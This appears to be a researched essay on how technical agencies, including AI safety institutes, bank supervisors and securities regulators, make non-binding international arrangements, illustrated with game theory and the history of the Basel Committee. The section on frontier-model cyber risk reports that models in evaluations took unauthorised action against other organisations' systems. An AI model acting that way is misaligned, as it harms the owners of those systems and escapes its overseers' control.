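# Technical agencies as go-betweens in non-binding international arrangements on AI safety

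## What technical agencies are and how they make agreements without treaties

A technical agency is a public body outside the foreign ministry, staffed mainly by specialists, that supervises, measures, tests or sets standards. Examples include bank supervisors, securities regulators, seismological services and disease control centres. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced AI models and develop ways to test them, are also technical agencies. The American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Technical agencies routinely deal with their foreign counterparts, and much of what they agree on never becomes a treaty. Usually they write it down in a memorandum of understanding (MOU), but sometimes they settle into a common practice. Such an understanding is a non-binding arrangement if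 it creates no obligation under international law.

Agreements between technical agencies tend to be practical. Two agencies may promise to exchange data or run a test together. They may also agree on mutual recognition, where each accepts the other's tests or inspections instead of repeating them, or on incident notification, where one warns the other about a serious event that may affect it. Governments that want to cooperate on the risks of advanced AI can use the same kind of agreement, and the AI safety institutes already have an international network. Lawyers and political scientists have argued for half a century about how far governments can rely on such agreements.

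The head of a technical agency speaks only for the agency, within its legal powers and on its one subject, whereas a diplomat speaks for the whole government, on instructions, and can link subjects, for example by offering a concession on tariffs in return for one on arms. Unofficial talks between private experts, which diplomats call track two, are even further from ordinary diplomacy. A professor or a retired general can suggest ideas that no serving official could, but can't follow up by sharing agency files or changing a rule.

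### Where an agency stands in the middle

An intermediary carries information, proposals or assurances between parties that do not deal with each other directly. A technical agency can do this in three places.

A technical agency can act as a go-between for governments. Staff at two measurement agencies that already exchange readings know whom to contact at the other agency, and they can stay in touch even when their countries' foreign ministries have little contact.

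A technical agency can also act as a go-between for a government and the companies that hold the information. For example, a foreign government cannot demand a bank's books, so it has to get what it needs through the bank's supervisor, which can. In AI, much of the relevant knowledge is held by the companies that build frontier models (general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability at the time). An institute that runs evaluations (structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves) learns things that neither its own ministers nor a foreign counterpart could easily find out.

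A technical agency can also act as a go-between for specialists and political leaders. It puts measurements into a form a minister can use to make a decision, then turns that decision into a test or a rule. International finance has formalised this role. Zaring's *The Globalized Governance of Finance* describes the layers that developed after the 2008 crisis: a political overseer at the top, a supervisory body below it, and networks of specialised regulators at the bottom who write the rules.

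These positions can interfere with each other. A company that expects the agency to share its data abroad has a reason to provide less of it, and a leader who distrusts the foreign counterpart can order the agency to stop contact.

### What makes an arrangement non-binding

Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway (2023), in *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements*, define a non-binding agreement as one between states, or between a state and an international organisation, that international law does not govern. If one side breaks it, the legal rules on compliance and state responsibility for breach do not apply.

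An agreement's signatory, lack of parliamentary ratification or title does not establish that it is non-binding. Under the criteria in the US State Department's rule *Publication, Coordination, and Reporting of International Agreements*, published in the Federal Register in 2023, an agreement that an agency signs in its own name can be as binding as one signed for the government as a whole. Presidents also regularly conclude executive agreements that bind the United States without the two-thirds Senate vote that a treaty needs. A document called a "memorandum of understanding" or a "technical arrangement" may or may not create obligations.

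A text is a binding international agreement only if the parties intend to be legally bound under international law. The department cites the Final Act of the Helsinki conference on European security as a text with political or moral weight but no legal force. Wording is evidence of what the parties intended. Vague language, with no objective standard for judging performance, most often reflects a wish not to be bound. The absence of the usual closing clauses on signature and entry into force can reflect the same wish.

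Technical agencies have particular difficulty keeping their arrangements non-binding, because their work requires precision. The same rule lists continuing scientific or technical cooperation, including exchanging information and pooling data, among the arrangements that may amount to binding agreements. An MOU that specifies which laboratory sends which data by which date therefore looks more like a contract than a summit communiqué does. Its drafters need to state that they intend no legal obligation, and the State Department asks agencies to consult it early partly to make sure the text says so clearly.

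### Why governments choose the form

The standard account is *Why Are Some International Agreements Informal?* (1991), by the political scientist Charles Lipson. He argues that the purpose of treaties is to make promises credible, because states stake their national reputations on keeping them. Governments choose informal agreements because they stake less on them. Such agreements let governments avoid a formal, visible pledge and the political obstacles to ratification. They can also be made quickly and quietly, and governments can later change the terms or withdraw. Lipson thinks informal agreements can cover major matters too, such as the one that ended the Cuban missile crisis.

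Lipson's term "informal" is broader than "non-binding". It covers everything from oral bargains to detailed executive agreements, some of which are legally binding. In a note, he even claims that international law treats virtually all commitments as binding, including those made by a lower-level bureaucracy. The American criteria depend on whether the parties intend to be bound, so they leave agencies much more room to make non-binding commitments.

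One of Lipson's examples shows a drawback of this flexibility, which is that a government can easily make a promise without the legislature before it has fully committed to it. In March 1981 the State Department announced that the United States would not undercut SALT II, an arms control treaty with the Soviet Union that the Senate had never approved, as long as the Soviets did the same. Lipson writes that international lawyers saw this as a clear commitment. But the Reagan administration argued about it internally for another year before the President publicly endorsed the position, and even then he left it uncertain which parts of the treaty the United States would observe. By 1985 he was accusing Moscow of violations and reserving the right to respond.

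Bradley and two fellow law professors report that the Clinton administration sent the Senate about 23 treaties a year, the George W. Bush administration about 12 and the Obama administration about five. When a House committee asked Secretary of State John Kerry in 2015 why the nuclear deal with Iran was not a treaty, he answered that getting treaties through the Senate had become "physically impossible". Non-binding agreements need no vote, and the executive branch maintains that it can make them on practically any topic. To count them, the three professors sent freedom-of-information requests to more than twenty federal agencies, and their databases hold more than three thousand agreements. For a long time agencies could conclude these agreements without the State Department knowing, because the internal approval procedure covered only binding ones.

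*Nonbinding International Agreements*, a set of slides by Hathaway for the Council of Europe, lists reasons negotiators might still want a binding agreement: direct enforceability, the help of domestic courts, and the signal that a formal promise sends. But binding and non-binding agreements differ less than someone used to national law might expect, because international law relies heavily on reciprocity and reputation, which also affect a government that breaks an MOU.

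### The American duty to report

In December 2022 Congress amended the Case-Zablocki Act, a 1972 law that required the executive branch to report binding agreements other than treaties. Since 19 September 2023 the Act has also covered what it calls qualifying non-binding instruments. An agency that concludes one has 15 days to send the text to the State Department. Each month the Secretary of State must send Congress the texts finalised the month before, with the legal authority for each. The department must publish most of them within 120 days after they take effect.

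According to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026), an instrument is "qualifying" if it meets two conditions. First, the other party must be a foreign government, an international organisation or another foreign entity, which can include a non-state body such as a company. Second, either the instrument "could reasonably be expected to have a significant impact" on US foreign policy, or the chair or senior opposition member of one of the two foreign affairs committees has requested it in writing. In April 2025, a senator used such a request to obtain the terms on which El Salvador was detaining people the United States had removed.

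An instrument's significance depends on the whole context, including how much it matters to relations with the other country, whether it affects the rights of people in the United States and whether it creates a new commitment or risk for the nation. The Department of State removed some misleading text from the criteria in December 2023. Under the October 2023 version, a purely technical instrument could qualify if, for instance, it was particularly important to a bilateral relationship, while ongoing cooperation counted for less than a new initiative. Instruments made under the authorities of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies are exempt.

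The reports so far vary widely and include a memorandum that the United States and Iran signed in Islamabad on 17 June 2026 and a multilateral understanding on the responsible military use of AI. They are not a complete record of what agencies agree. The agency that negotiated an instrument is the first to judge whether it is significant, so a routine memorandum between two laboratories may never appear.

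Compliance has been patchy as well. GAO's *International Commitments* (2026), an audit by Congress's watchdog, counted 311 binding agreements and non-binding instruments that the State Department reported between October 2023 and March 2025. Ninety were late at some stage. Agencies still don't need the department's authorisation to conclude a non-binding instrument; the department just asks them each month for any that qualify. The publisher of the online magazine *Lawfare* has sued over late and missing texts, and on 31 August 2026 a federal court let the case go ahead. Even perfect compliance would let Congress see these arrangements but not veto them. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee acknowledged this in the Congressional Record (2022), calling the Act "a basic notification and publication requirement".

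### The case for networks, and Verdier's reply

Scholars noticed agency dealings long before legislators did. In *Transgovernmental Relations and International Organizations*, Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye (1974) objected to treating each state as a single actor. They defined transgovernmental relations as direct interactions among parts of different governments that cabinets or chief executives do not control or closely guide. Under this definition, an agency official who reads out a message that a minister drafted is conducting ordinary diplomacy. A transgovernmental network, meaning regular direct dealings between matching agencies without close political direction, exists only where the agencies have some discretion.

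Keohane and Nye thought that personal contact among officials and conflicts of interest between departments of the same government make such relations easier. When departments' interests conflict, an agency may have more in common with its foreign counterpart than with other parts of its own government. They also saw that one government can be more open to these relations than the other. By their account, smaller states including Canada, Spain and Israel had exploited the size and diversity of the US government, which was divided in its dealings with them while they acted as united governments.

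Thirty years later, the lawyer Anne-Marie Slaughter built a theory of world order on this. *A New World Order* (2004) describes a "disaggregated" world in which the main actors are government institutions, rather than unitary states, connected by increasingly dense networks. According to Ahdieh's *Coordination and Conflict* (2015), the theory was attractive because globalisation requires collective action but nobody wants a world government, and networks seemed to make collective action possible without one.

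The best evidence of how agencies make agreements without treaties comes from finance. Where no treaty existed, national regulators built informal bodies, such as the Basel Committee for banking. In Zaring's account, the regulators first agree on a non-binding international standard, and each then turns it into a domestic rule that binds the firms it supervises. The standard therefore has legal force only in countries where the regulator adopts such a rule.

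Pierre-Hugues Verdier argued in his 2009 article *Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits*, and the same year on the law blog Opinio Juris, that national regulators bargain for the domestic constituencies they answer to, not for the world at large. When a proposed standard would help one country more than another, regulators cannot compensate the loser with a concession in another field, because they have no authority there. So they water the standard down, or powerful states impose the one they prefer. Each regulator then comes under pressure at home to apply the standard loosely, and the network has no means of monitoring or enforcing it.

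He tested this on banking, securities and competition policy. Networks worked well where interests converged, for example when regulators in developed markets pursued securities fraud together, or when competition authorities made their merger review procedures more consistent. Interests diverged with offshore financial centres, many of which attract business through light regulation, and their cooperation involved a good deal of coercion from larger countries.

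### Two games

Simple game theory shows why the difference matters. In each cell of the tables below, the first number is country 1's payoff and the second is country 2's. Higher numbers are better.

The first case is a coordination problem, in which each side wants to do what the other does. Two agencies must choose a measurement method, and their results are useful only if both use the same method. Country 1 already uses method A, and country 2 uses method B.

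| | Country 2 uses A | Country 2 uses B |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1 uses A | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Country 1 uses B | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Suppose they agree on A. Country 1 gets 3 and Country 2 gets 2, though Country 2 would have got 3 from an agreement on B. If either country then switches to B alone, the methods no longer match and the country that switched gets 0. Neither gains by breaking the agreement, so the agreement needs no inspectors or penalties. The same reasoning holds for an agreement on B.

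The agreement also benefits the country that doesn't get its preferred method. If the two countries cannot talk and have to guess, the game has an equilibrium in which each picks its own favourite with probability 3/5. They then choose the same method only 48 per cent of the time, and each has an expected payoff of 1.2, compared with 2 if they had agreed on the method it likes less.

In a restraint problem, both sides gain if both hold back from something, such as running a risky experiment or releasing a dangerous system early. But each side gains more if it alone breaks the agreement.

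| | Country 2 holds back | Country 2 goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1 holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Country 1 goes ahead | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Suppose countries 1 and 2 agree to hold back. If country 2 holds back, country 1 gets 3 by holding back too and 4 by going ahead. If country 2 goes ahead, country 1 gets 1 by holding back and 2 by going ahead. Country 1 therefore gets one point more by going ahead, whatever country 2 does, and country 2 faces the same payoffs. Both go ahead and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each by holding back. Talking does not help, because each side can promise restraint and still do better by breaking the promise.

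Something has to change the payoffs. A penalty of more than 1 would be enough if it were certain, but if only one breach in four is detected, the penalty has to exceed 4. Repetition can also make countries keep the agreement. Suppose the countries face the same choice every month and value next month's payoff at a fraction *d* of this month's. Once they discover a breach, they stop holding back for good. If discovery takes one month, cheating yields 4 in the first month and 2 in every later month, while keeping the agreement yields 3 every month. Keeping it pays when 3 ≥ 4(1 − *d*) + 2*d*, which means *d* ≥ 1/2. If discovery takes *k* months, the condition becomes *d*^*k* ≥ 1/2, so for a breach that stays hidden for a year, *d* must be at least about 0.94. Slow detection can therefore make an agreement fail even between quite patient governments. Technical agencies may be good at detection,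 provided that somebody gives them access.

The first table also shows where Verdier's critics have a point. Each country prefers its own method, but the agreement still holds. Ahdieh's objection is that conflict of interest alone does not make networks useless, because in plenty of conflicts both sides are still better off using the same method. Verdier can fairly answer that somebody must first choose A or B, and that a regulator with nothing to trade is badly placed to make that choice.

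Ahdieh also discusses a game that lies between the two, the stag hunt. Two hunters who cooperate to catch a stag get 4 each. A hunter who goes for a hare gets 1 whatever the other does, and one who hunts the stag alone gets −1. Neither gains by abandoning a partner who cooperates, but cooperation can still fail if each fears that the other won't. With these numbers, hunting the stag is the better choice only if the chance that the other hunter will too is above 40 per cent. An agency that can credibly raise a government's confidence in the other's cooperation from 30 to 50 per cent therefore makes cooperating the better choice, without any enforcement. The same reassurance is useless in the restraint problem. Which game rival governments are in depends on whether they would rather go ahead alone than hold back together, and they may not know this about each other.

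In a 2009 response to Verdier on Opinio Juris, David Zaring made the more practical objection that the comparison was unfair, since states break treaties too and large formal institutions often sit idle. He added that solving coordination problems is valuable in itself, and that specialists may spot the chance to do so sooner than diplomats at a summit. In his later book he writes that financial cooperation proved "sticky", with even the first Trump administration's appointees continuing to support it while the administration pulled out of other international commitments. That is decent evidence that a network can outlast a change of government, though continued support is weaker evidence than continued compliance under pressure would be. Zaring's own support for the networks in 2009 was qualified. The financial crisis was then under way, the Basel Committee and its sister networks had produced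 almost no response, and the G20, a forum of political leaders, had taken charge.

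## Bank supervisors and central banks: the Basel Committee

Bank supervisors have cooperated without a treaty since 1974 through the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, the first major network of financial regulators. They have had a good deal of success dividing up the work of supervision, but have found it much harder to hold each other to a common limit on risk.

Bank supervisors and central banks started without a treaty because no treaty organisation covered their work. *The Political Economy of International Financial Regulation* (Verdier, 2013) traces this gap to the Bretton Woods settlement of 1944, which created the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and a system of fixed exchange rates. Its planners expected governments to restrict the movement of private capital across borders, so they made no provision for regulating it. By 1973 the major industrial countries had abandoned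 fixed rates, and banks were expanding abroad. The number of American banks with foreign branches rose from fewer than ten in 1960 to more than a hundred in 1977, and the branches' assets grew from under $4 billion to $230 billion. National supervisors had to deal with the consequences, but they had no authority to sign treaties.

In 1974 Bankhaus Herstatt, a German bank, collapsed after making bad bets on the dollar. American banks that had sold it Deutschmarks never received the dollars it owed them. Franklin National Bank in the United States failed the same year. Both banks were modestly sized (Zaring 2014, *A Paradigm of Global Financial Regulation*), but their failures disrupted lending between banks and showed how little supervisors in different countries coordinated.

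The central bank governors of the Group of Ten, a club of rich countries, responded by forming the Basel Committee, which brought together supervisors from twelve countries. George Blunden of the Bank of England said members would learn from each other and improve their own systems, without trying to make those systems the same. The committee had no formal voting procedure, and for decades it did not systematically check whether members followed its standards.

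### The Concordat and the question of who pays

The committee's first major product was the Concordat of 1975, an informal agreement on who supervises a bank that operates in several countries. The home country's supervisor took primary responsibility for checking that the bank and its foreign branches were solvent, meaning that they owned more than they owed. The members also agreed which country should lead on other aspects of supervision.

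The Basel Committee did not settle who would pay if a bank got into trouble. Some members wanted the Concordat to name the lender of last resort, the central bank that lends to a bank when nobody else will, but the committee could not agree. It also did not decide which country would insure deposits in foreign branches or take charge of winding up a failed bank. In September 1974 the Group of Ten governors had announced that the means for emergency support were available and that they would use them if necessary, but they did not say who would provide them.

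The failure of the Italian bank Banco Ambrosiano in 1982 tested this. The Bank of Italy did not consider itself bound to lend to the bank's foreign subsidiary. The committee's chairman supported the Bank of Italy's position, arguing that the Concordat covered supervision, not emergency lending. The members wrote that exclusion into a revised version in 1983.

The 1991 collapse of the Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI), a global bank, exposed a gap in supervision. BCCI had for years avoided effective consolidated supervision, in which one supervisor examines the accounts of the whole group together. Without it, a group can keep its losses in whichever unit its supervisors watch least closely. Agreeing that a bank's home supervisor should lead also gives host countries little protection if that supervisor is weak. The United States and European countries pressed for revisions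 to the Concordat because they worried about weak home supervision of foreign banks operating in their markets.

Verdier judges that the revised Concordat gave supervisors a workable system. He thinks it succeeded partly because they gave up little. Cooperation helped them enforce existing laws and strengthened their authority over banks, and they could still refuse to help in a politically sensitive case.

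Winding up a failed bank is much harder, because one country's gain is another's loss. Suppose a bank owes 100 to creditors in country A and 100 to creditors in country B. It fails with assets worth 120 in A and 40 in B. If one authority collects all 160 and shares it equally, creditors in both countries get back 80 per cent. If each country pays its own creditors first and hands over only what is left, A's creditors get their full 100 and B's get 60. Before the failure, neither government knows where the assets will be, so both might agree to share. Afterwards, officials in A would have to explain to creditors there why they should accept 80 instead of 100.

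Economists call this a time inconsistency problem, because a promise that is sensible when made becomes unattractive when it has to be kept. Regulators expect each other to break such promises, so they rarely make them. Under American rules, even assets that a foreign bank's head office owns in the United States go first to the creditors of its American branch. When Iceland's banks collapsed in the financial crisis, the government initially declined to compensate foreign depositors. Some host countries protect themselves by making foreign banks keep assets locally, which raises the cost of operating across borders.

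In the same crisis, central banks used currency swap lines to lend across borders without first settling who would rescue which bank. In 2007 and 2008 the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, gave other central banks dollars in exchange for their own currencies, and the two sides agreed to reverse the exchange later at the same rate. Each foreign central bank lent the dollars to commercial banks in its own country and had to repay the Federal Reserve even if those banks defaulted, so the Federal Reserve had to judge only the central bank's ability to pay.

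The arrangement worked because each central bank could create its own currency and already had the legal power to exchange it, so neither needed a legislative vote during a crisis. A supervisor without these powers cannot make the same offer, because a promise to repay foreign depositors would commit the finance ministry's money.

### The 1988 capital accord

A bank's capital is, roughly, the money its owners have at stake. It absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything. The Latin American debt crisis of the 1980s left many international banks with too little capital, especially in the United States and the United Kingdom. Regulators in both countries wanted to require more but feared putting their own banks at a disadvantage. American officials worried in particular about Japanese banks, which operated under laxer rules.

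Setting bank capital rules is a restraint problem, because every country may be better off if all banks hold more capital, but each can win business for its own banks by relaxing its rule. Under pressure from the United States and the United Kingdom, the other Group of Ten authorities agreed to a common standard in 1988, now usually called Basel I. It defined what counted as capital, weighted a bank's assets by their risk, and required banks to hold capital equal to at least 8 per cent of the weighted total.

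A bank with 300 in assets might hold 100 in company loans, weighted at 100 per cent, and 100 in home loans, weighted at 50 per cent. The other 100 might be in bonds, weighted at 0 per cent, issued by governments in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

| Asset | Amount | Weight | Weighted amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company loans | 100 | 100% | 100 |
| Mortgages | 100 | 50% | 50 |
| OECD government bonds | 100 | 0% | 0 |
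| Total | 300 | | 150 |

The bank needs capital of 8 per cent of 150, which is 12, and can borrow the other 288. Lending another 100 to companies would require 8 more capital, while buying another 100 of the government bonds would require none. The 12 of capital is only 4 per cent of the bank's total assets, so a 4 per cent loss on those assets would wipe it out.

The example also shows why banks resist such rules. If the bank makes a profit of 3, its owners earn 25 per cent on their 12 of capital. If the regulator made them put in 24, the same profit would be a return of 12.5 per cent, or somewhat more because the bank would pay interest on less debt. The owners can lose only what they have invested. Losses beyond that fall on creditors, the deposit insurer or taxpayers, so the owners have an incentive to put in less capital than would be best for everyone.

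Scholars disagree about whom the accord served. Ethan Kapstein, a political scientist who studied the committee up to the early 1990s, concluded that regulators had used informal cooperation to keep effective control of international banks while each country remained responsible for its own. In his reading, experts worked out how to deal with a shared danger. In their 1998 article *Redistributive Cooperation*, Thomas Oatley and Robert Nabors instead treated the accord as a rule that transferred wealth by shifting costs onto foreign banks.

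Oatley and Nabors better explain how the committee reached agreement. David Singer's book *Regulating Capital* (2007), on which Verdier relies, describes two countries whose banks had suffered similar shocks at the same time and whose legislators were demanding tougher rules. Their regulators could not easily act alone, so they pushed the other members to join. They would not have needed to push if every member had felt the danger equally. Still, the shared danger was real, and a rule can both shift costs abroad and make banks safer.

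### The securities talks that failed

In the early 1990s, securities regulators tried and failed to write standards, through the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), for how much capital firms that trade shares and bonds must hold against losses. Bank supervisors had just settled a similar question for banks. According to Singer, only the United Kingdom was facing a crisis among its securities firms, and it supported the effort. The United States and Japan were indifferent or hostile.

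Technical knowledge is unlikely to explain the difference, because both groups were specialists working on similar rules at nearly the same time. Singer's cases suggest that a common safety standard succeeds only when several major countries face a crisis together and are willing and able to make others join. A few negotiations are limited evidence for this, but it also fits the record of insurance regulators, who did not attempt international capital rules until the 2000s.

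The absence of a rule for securities firms may have done harm years later, in the 2008 crisis. Before the crisis, American commercial banks faced an overall limit on borrowing relative to their assets. The largest investment banks, which the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervised under looser rules, had no such limit. They borrowed more and earned more, and in the crisis every one of them failed, merged or needed a government rescue. An international accord might not have prevented this, since American regulators would still have had to apply it strictly.

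### How members loosened the accords

Basel I spread beyond the Group of Ten in the 1990s, and more than a hundred jurisdictions have since adopted some version of the Basel standards. But some countries did not fully apply the rules they had adopted. By the mid-1990s, regulators elsewhere knew that Japan was letting its banks greatly overstate their capital, which was actually well below the required level. Verdier thinks they probably tolerated this because Japan was in a long downturn and its banks no longer threatened their own banks. Germany allowed its banks to count some preferred stock as capital, contrary to the accord. Other regulators could not force it to stop, and by then their own banks wanted looser rules too.

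A looser definition of capital can undo the rule even if the 8 per cent minimum stays the same. Suppose the bank in the example reports the required 12 of capital, but 4 of that is an instrument that would not absorb losses. Its real capital is 8, or 5.3 per cent of its weighted assets, but its reported ratio is still 8 per cent.

Weak supervision is even harder to see from abroad. A regulator can leave a rule unchanged but tell examiners to be less strict, or assign fewer of them. In the 1990s and 2000s, American bank regulators let banks expand in subprime mortgages and privately traded derivatives through a long series of obscure rulings. Even regulators in the same country found the combined effect hard to assess, and it was harder still for foreign regulators.

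Verdier disputes the view of many political scientists that markets would enforce the standards because investors would avoid banks and countries that ignored them. The spread of Basel I to so many countries looks like evidence for that view. But Verdier argues that shareholders profit from thin capital, while deposit insurance and the expectation of a rescue give creditors less reason to object. If markets had restrained banks well enough, governments would not have needed capital rules. Investors can check whether a country has adopted the standard, but they rarely know how strictly its supervisors apply it.

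The committee also rewrote the standard, proposing a major revision in 1999 and adopting it as Basel II in 2004. The old risk weights had become crude compared with the systems large banks used to measure their own risks, so the new rules let banks supply many of the numbers used to calculate their capital requirements. Regulators gained wide discretion over whether to accept those numbers. The largest international banks strongly supported the change because they expected it to let them hold less capital.

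Lall (2014), in *The Distributional Consequences of International Finance*, offers an explanation for why such firms get their way. The rules are so technical that officials rely on people with experience at the largest institutions, and often know them personally. These people hear about a proposal before anyone else and help draft it. By the time smaller banks or banks from poorer countries comment, the regulators have spent years on a text of hundreds of pages and don't want to start again. Lall adds that the regulators in such networks don't answer directly to the voters and businesses that lose out, so they have less reason than a government to block a finished draft.

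According to this theory, an agency's dependence on outside expertise shapes its rules well before countries begin formal bargaining. Lall applied the theory to the negotiations over Basel II and Basel III, the stricter standard that followed the 2008 crisis, and found that it explained both better than theories based on the market power of large states.

### Basel III in the United States

The United States has still not completed its adoption of Basel III. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Reserve share the job. In March 2026 they withdrew a contested 2023 proposal and issued three new ones (R Street Institute, *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update*, 2026). Bautzer and Wilkes (2026) reported in *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal* that bank risk teams would struggle to get the resources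 to start preparing because the new proposals had no deadline.

Better Markets, an advocacy group, has sued the Federal Reserve and Michelle Bowman, its vice chair for supervision. According to *Fed Says Better Markets' Capital Rule Bias Suit Is Premature* (Perera, 2026), the group accuses Bowman of secretly meeting the heads of large banks to manipulate the new rules. The Federal Reserve asked the court in November to dismiss the case, arguing that the rules were not yet final. The allegation is unproven, but it concerns the kind of early, private access that Lall describes.

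On 1 December 2026, Bowman told Congress that she expected the Federal Reserve to vote on the final rules by the end of the year (Schroeder, *Bowman*, 2026). She also expected to finish a related rule on extra capital for the largest global banks soon, and said this would give banks more certainty when they plan their capital (Anadolu Ajansı, *Fed yetkilisi Bowman, Basel III sermaye teklifini kısa sürede bitirmeyi bekliyor*, 2026).

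Other committee members could do little about the delay, because the American agencies choose when to write a Basel standard into their own rules and how closely to follow it. The United States had also been slow with Basel II, which it had still not fully implemented in 2013, nine years after the committee adopted it.

### Verdier's scorecard

Verdier groups half a century of financial cooperation under five aims. For each aim, he rates how much national regulators, large financial firms and the governments of the great powers supported it. He argues that an initiative usually needs strong support from at least one of these groups and no resistance from the other two.

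| Aim | Regulators | Large firms | Great powers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help each other supervise and enforce | Strongly for | Neutral | For | Very good |
| Open markets by aligning rules | Neutral | Strongly for | For | Good |
| Make particular countries regulate better | Neutral | Neutral | For | Mixed |
| Adopt stricter safety rules | Neutral to strongly for | Strongly against | Neutral to strongly for | Poor |
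| Commit to a joint way of winding up banks | Neutral | Neutral | Neutral | Very poor |

The Concordat belongs in the first row, Basel I in the fourth and the problem of failed banks in the fifth. Basel I is the main exception to the poor result in its row. Verdier thinks that regulators can sometimes overcome the banks' opposition just after a crisis, but that the banks regain influence as memories of the crisis fade.

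The second aim succeeded because companies wanted it. A firm that sells shares in several countries saves money by using one set of accounts and one disclosure form. The private body that writes international accounting standards had a budget of only $30 million in 2009, and 80 per cent of it came from fundraising, mostly from large companies and accounting firms. Agreement also required little change from the United States, because IOSCO modelled its disclosure form closely on the American one. Settling on a common form is a coordination problem, so the arrangement needs no enforcement.

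The third aim required change from countries that did not want it. After the Asian financial crisis of 1997 and 1998, rich countries wanted stronger bank regulation in the region, and the IMF made reforms a condition of its loans. Andrew Walter's study describes "mock compliance", in which governments adopted the standards but ignored them where powerful people stood to lose. Politicians kept control of supposedly independent bank regulators, which overlooked illegal lending to insiders. The IMF often could not find out, and was reluctant to declare its own borrowers in breach. Verdier marks the overall result as neutral in his table, but in his text he counts it among the three failures.

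Verdier rated both the interests and the results in the table himself, from the same histories, so the table summarises his explanation more than it tests it. The contrast between bank capital and securities capital is better evidence, because the two negotiations were alike in many other ways.

He does not conclude that treaties would have solved the remaining problems, some of which may have no solution that the great powers would accept. But he doubts that governments chose informal networks simply because these work best. Informal networks let regulators keep their discretion, large firms avoid stricter rules, and powerful states retain more influence than they would have in a formal organisation. So all three have reasons to keep the networks even where they perform badly.

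### Cyber risk from frontier models

Since the 2008 crisis the Basel Committee has worked under the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which the G20 created to coordinate the separate networks and watch for risks across the whole financial system. Zaring notes that each country must send senior people to the FSB's full meetings, including a central bank governor and a deputy finance minister. Even so, the FSB's charter states that it creates no legal rights or obligations.

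In 2026 the FSB turned to the risk that advanced AI models pose to banks and markets. Its chair, Bailey, raised it on 31 August alongside the danger of a sharp fall in markets (Bailey 2026, *FSB Chair’s letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors*). He called cyber risk from frontier AI the "most immediate concern" for the global financial system (Martin 2026, *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*). The warning came after evaluations at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute in which models had taken unauthorised action against other organisations' systems. Bailey asked financial firms and technology providers to prepare for an event that disrupts many firms at once or disrupts a technology they all depend on. He also warned that G20 countries lacked systems to manage the deployment of advanced models (Reuters 2026, *AI-driven cyber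 risk is top concern for global financial stability, watchdog says*).

On 15 October the FSB published twelve recommended practices for financial institutions that adopt AI. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) describes four practices on governance, including the duties of boards and senior managers, and eight on managing an AI system's risks from its introduction to its retirement. The FSB also withdrew its July guidance that institutions should treat AI as "synthetic employees", and warned that AI agents do not reason like humans and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways.

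Few treaty bodies could have reversed their position in three months. But the letter and the practices are only warnings and advice. A bank supervisor acting alone would face the same difficulty in restricting risky uses of AI as in raising capital requirements. The FSB's report lists reduced competitiveness among the risks of not adopting AI.

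## Securities and audit regulators: shared investigation files and US inspections in China

In 2002, a decade after securities regulators failed to agree on capital rules, their international organisation, IOSCO, adopted a multilateral memorandum of understanding under which members help each other investigate fraud. Members now use it thousands of times a year, and Verdier counts it among the successes of informal financial regulation.

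American audit inspectors had a much harder time in China, where the authorities objected on national security grounds to letting them examine the files themselves. A memorandum signed in 2013 gave the inspectors little access. They got full access in 2022, after Congress threatened to remove Chinese companies from American stock exchanges.

### What one regulator can ask of another

Suppose a trader in one country buys shares on another country's exchange just before a takeover, through a company registered in a third. A regulator that suspects insider dealing needs the brokerage records, the bank records and the name of the person behind the company, but has no power to demand them abroad. Before 2002, some regulators had arranged such help through memoranda between pairs of regulators, a network that IOSCO (2022) describes as complicated and cumbersome to use. Covering every pair among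 130 regulators would take 8,385 memoranda.

IOSCO's *Multilateral Memorandum of Understanding Concerning Consultation and Cooperation* (2002) lets a regulator ask any other signatory for documents in its files. It can also ask the other regulator to collect records complete enough to reconstruct a transaction and to identify who ultimately owns or controls an account or a company, and to take a witness statement or, where local law permits, testimony under oath. The request has to set out the facts, the purpose and the laws that someone may have broken. The other regulator is not supposed to refuse merely because the conduct would be legal in its own country.

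The regulator that receives the request investigates under its own country's procedures. A foreign investigator may sit in on an interview if local law allows it, but otherwise depends on what the other regulator finds and sends.

A regulator can refuse a request that would require it to break domestic law, or one that duplicates a criminal case under way in its country against the same people. It can also refuse on grounds of public interest or "essential national interest", neither of which the memorandum defines. If it refuses, it should explain its reasons and consult the regulator that asked.

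Regulators hand over a bank's records more readily if they know how the records will be used and who will see them. The receiving regulator may use them for the purpose stated in its request and for closely related ones, such as bringing a civil case or assisting a criminal prosecution. It needs the supplying regulator's consent for any other use. Both regulators keep the request confidential. If a court in the receiving country orders disclosure, the receiving regulator should warn its counterpart before complying and claim whatever legal exemptions it can. It may still have to comply, because the memorandum is "not intended to create legally binding obligations or supersede domestic laws".

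A signatory can leave on 30 days' notice, but it must go on protecting the information it has already received.

### How a non-binding text changed binding law

IOSCO does not let a regulator sign until other regulators have checked its legal powers. The applicant fills in a questionnaire that asks, for each kind of help, which domestic laws let it obtain the information and pass it abroad, and it attaches copies of those laws. It also has to disclose any secrecy laws that might interfere. Teams that include enforcement specialists from other regulators compare the answers with the laws, and a committee of IOSCO chairs makes the decision. Before turning an applicant down, the committee has to name the provisions that the applicant lacks the power to carry out.

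A regulator that fails can commit to seeking the missing powers. IOSCO then lists it separately in Appendix B, and the regulator can apply again once it has those powers. Since a regulator usually cannot grant itself the power to open bank records, it normally needs a new law. As with the Basel standards, the binding force comes from domestic law, which here applies to the country's banks, brokers and witnesses.

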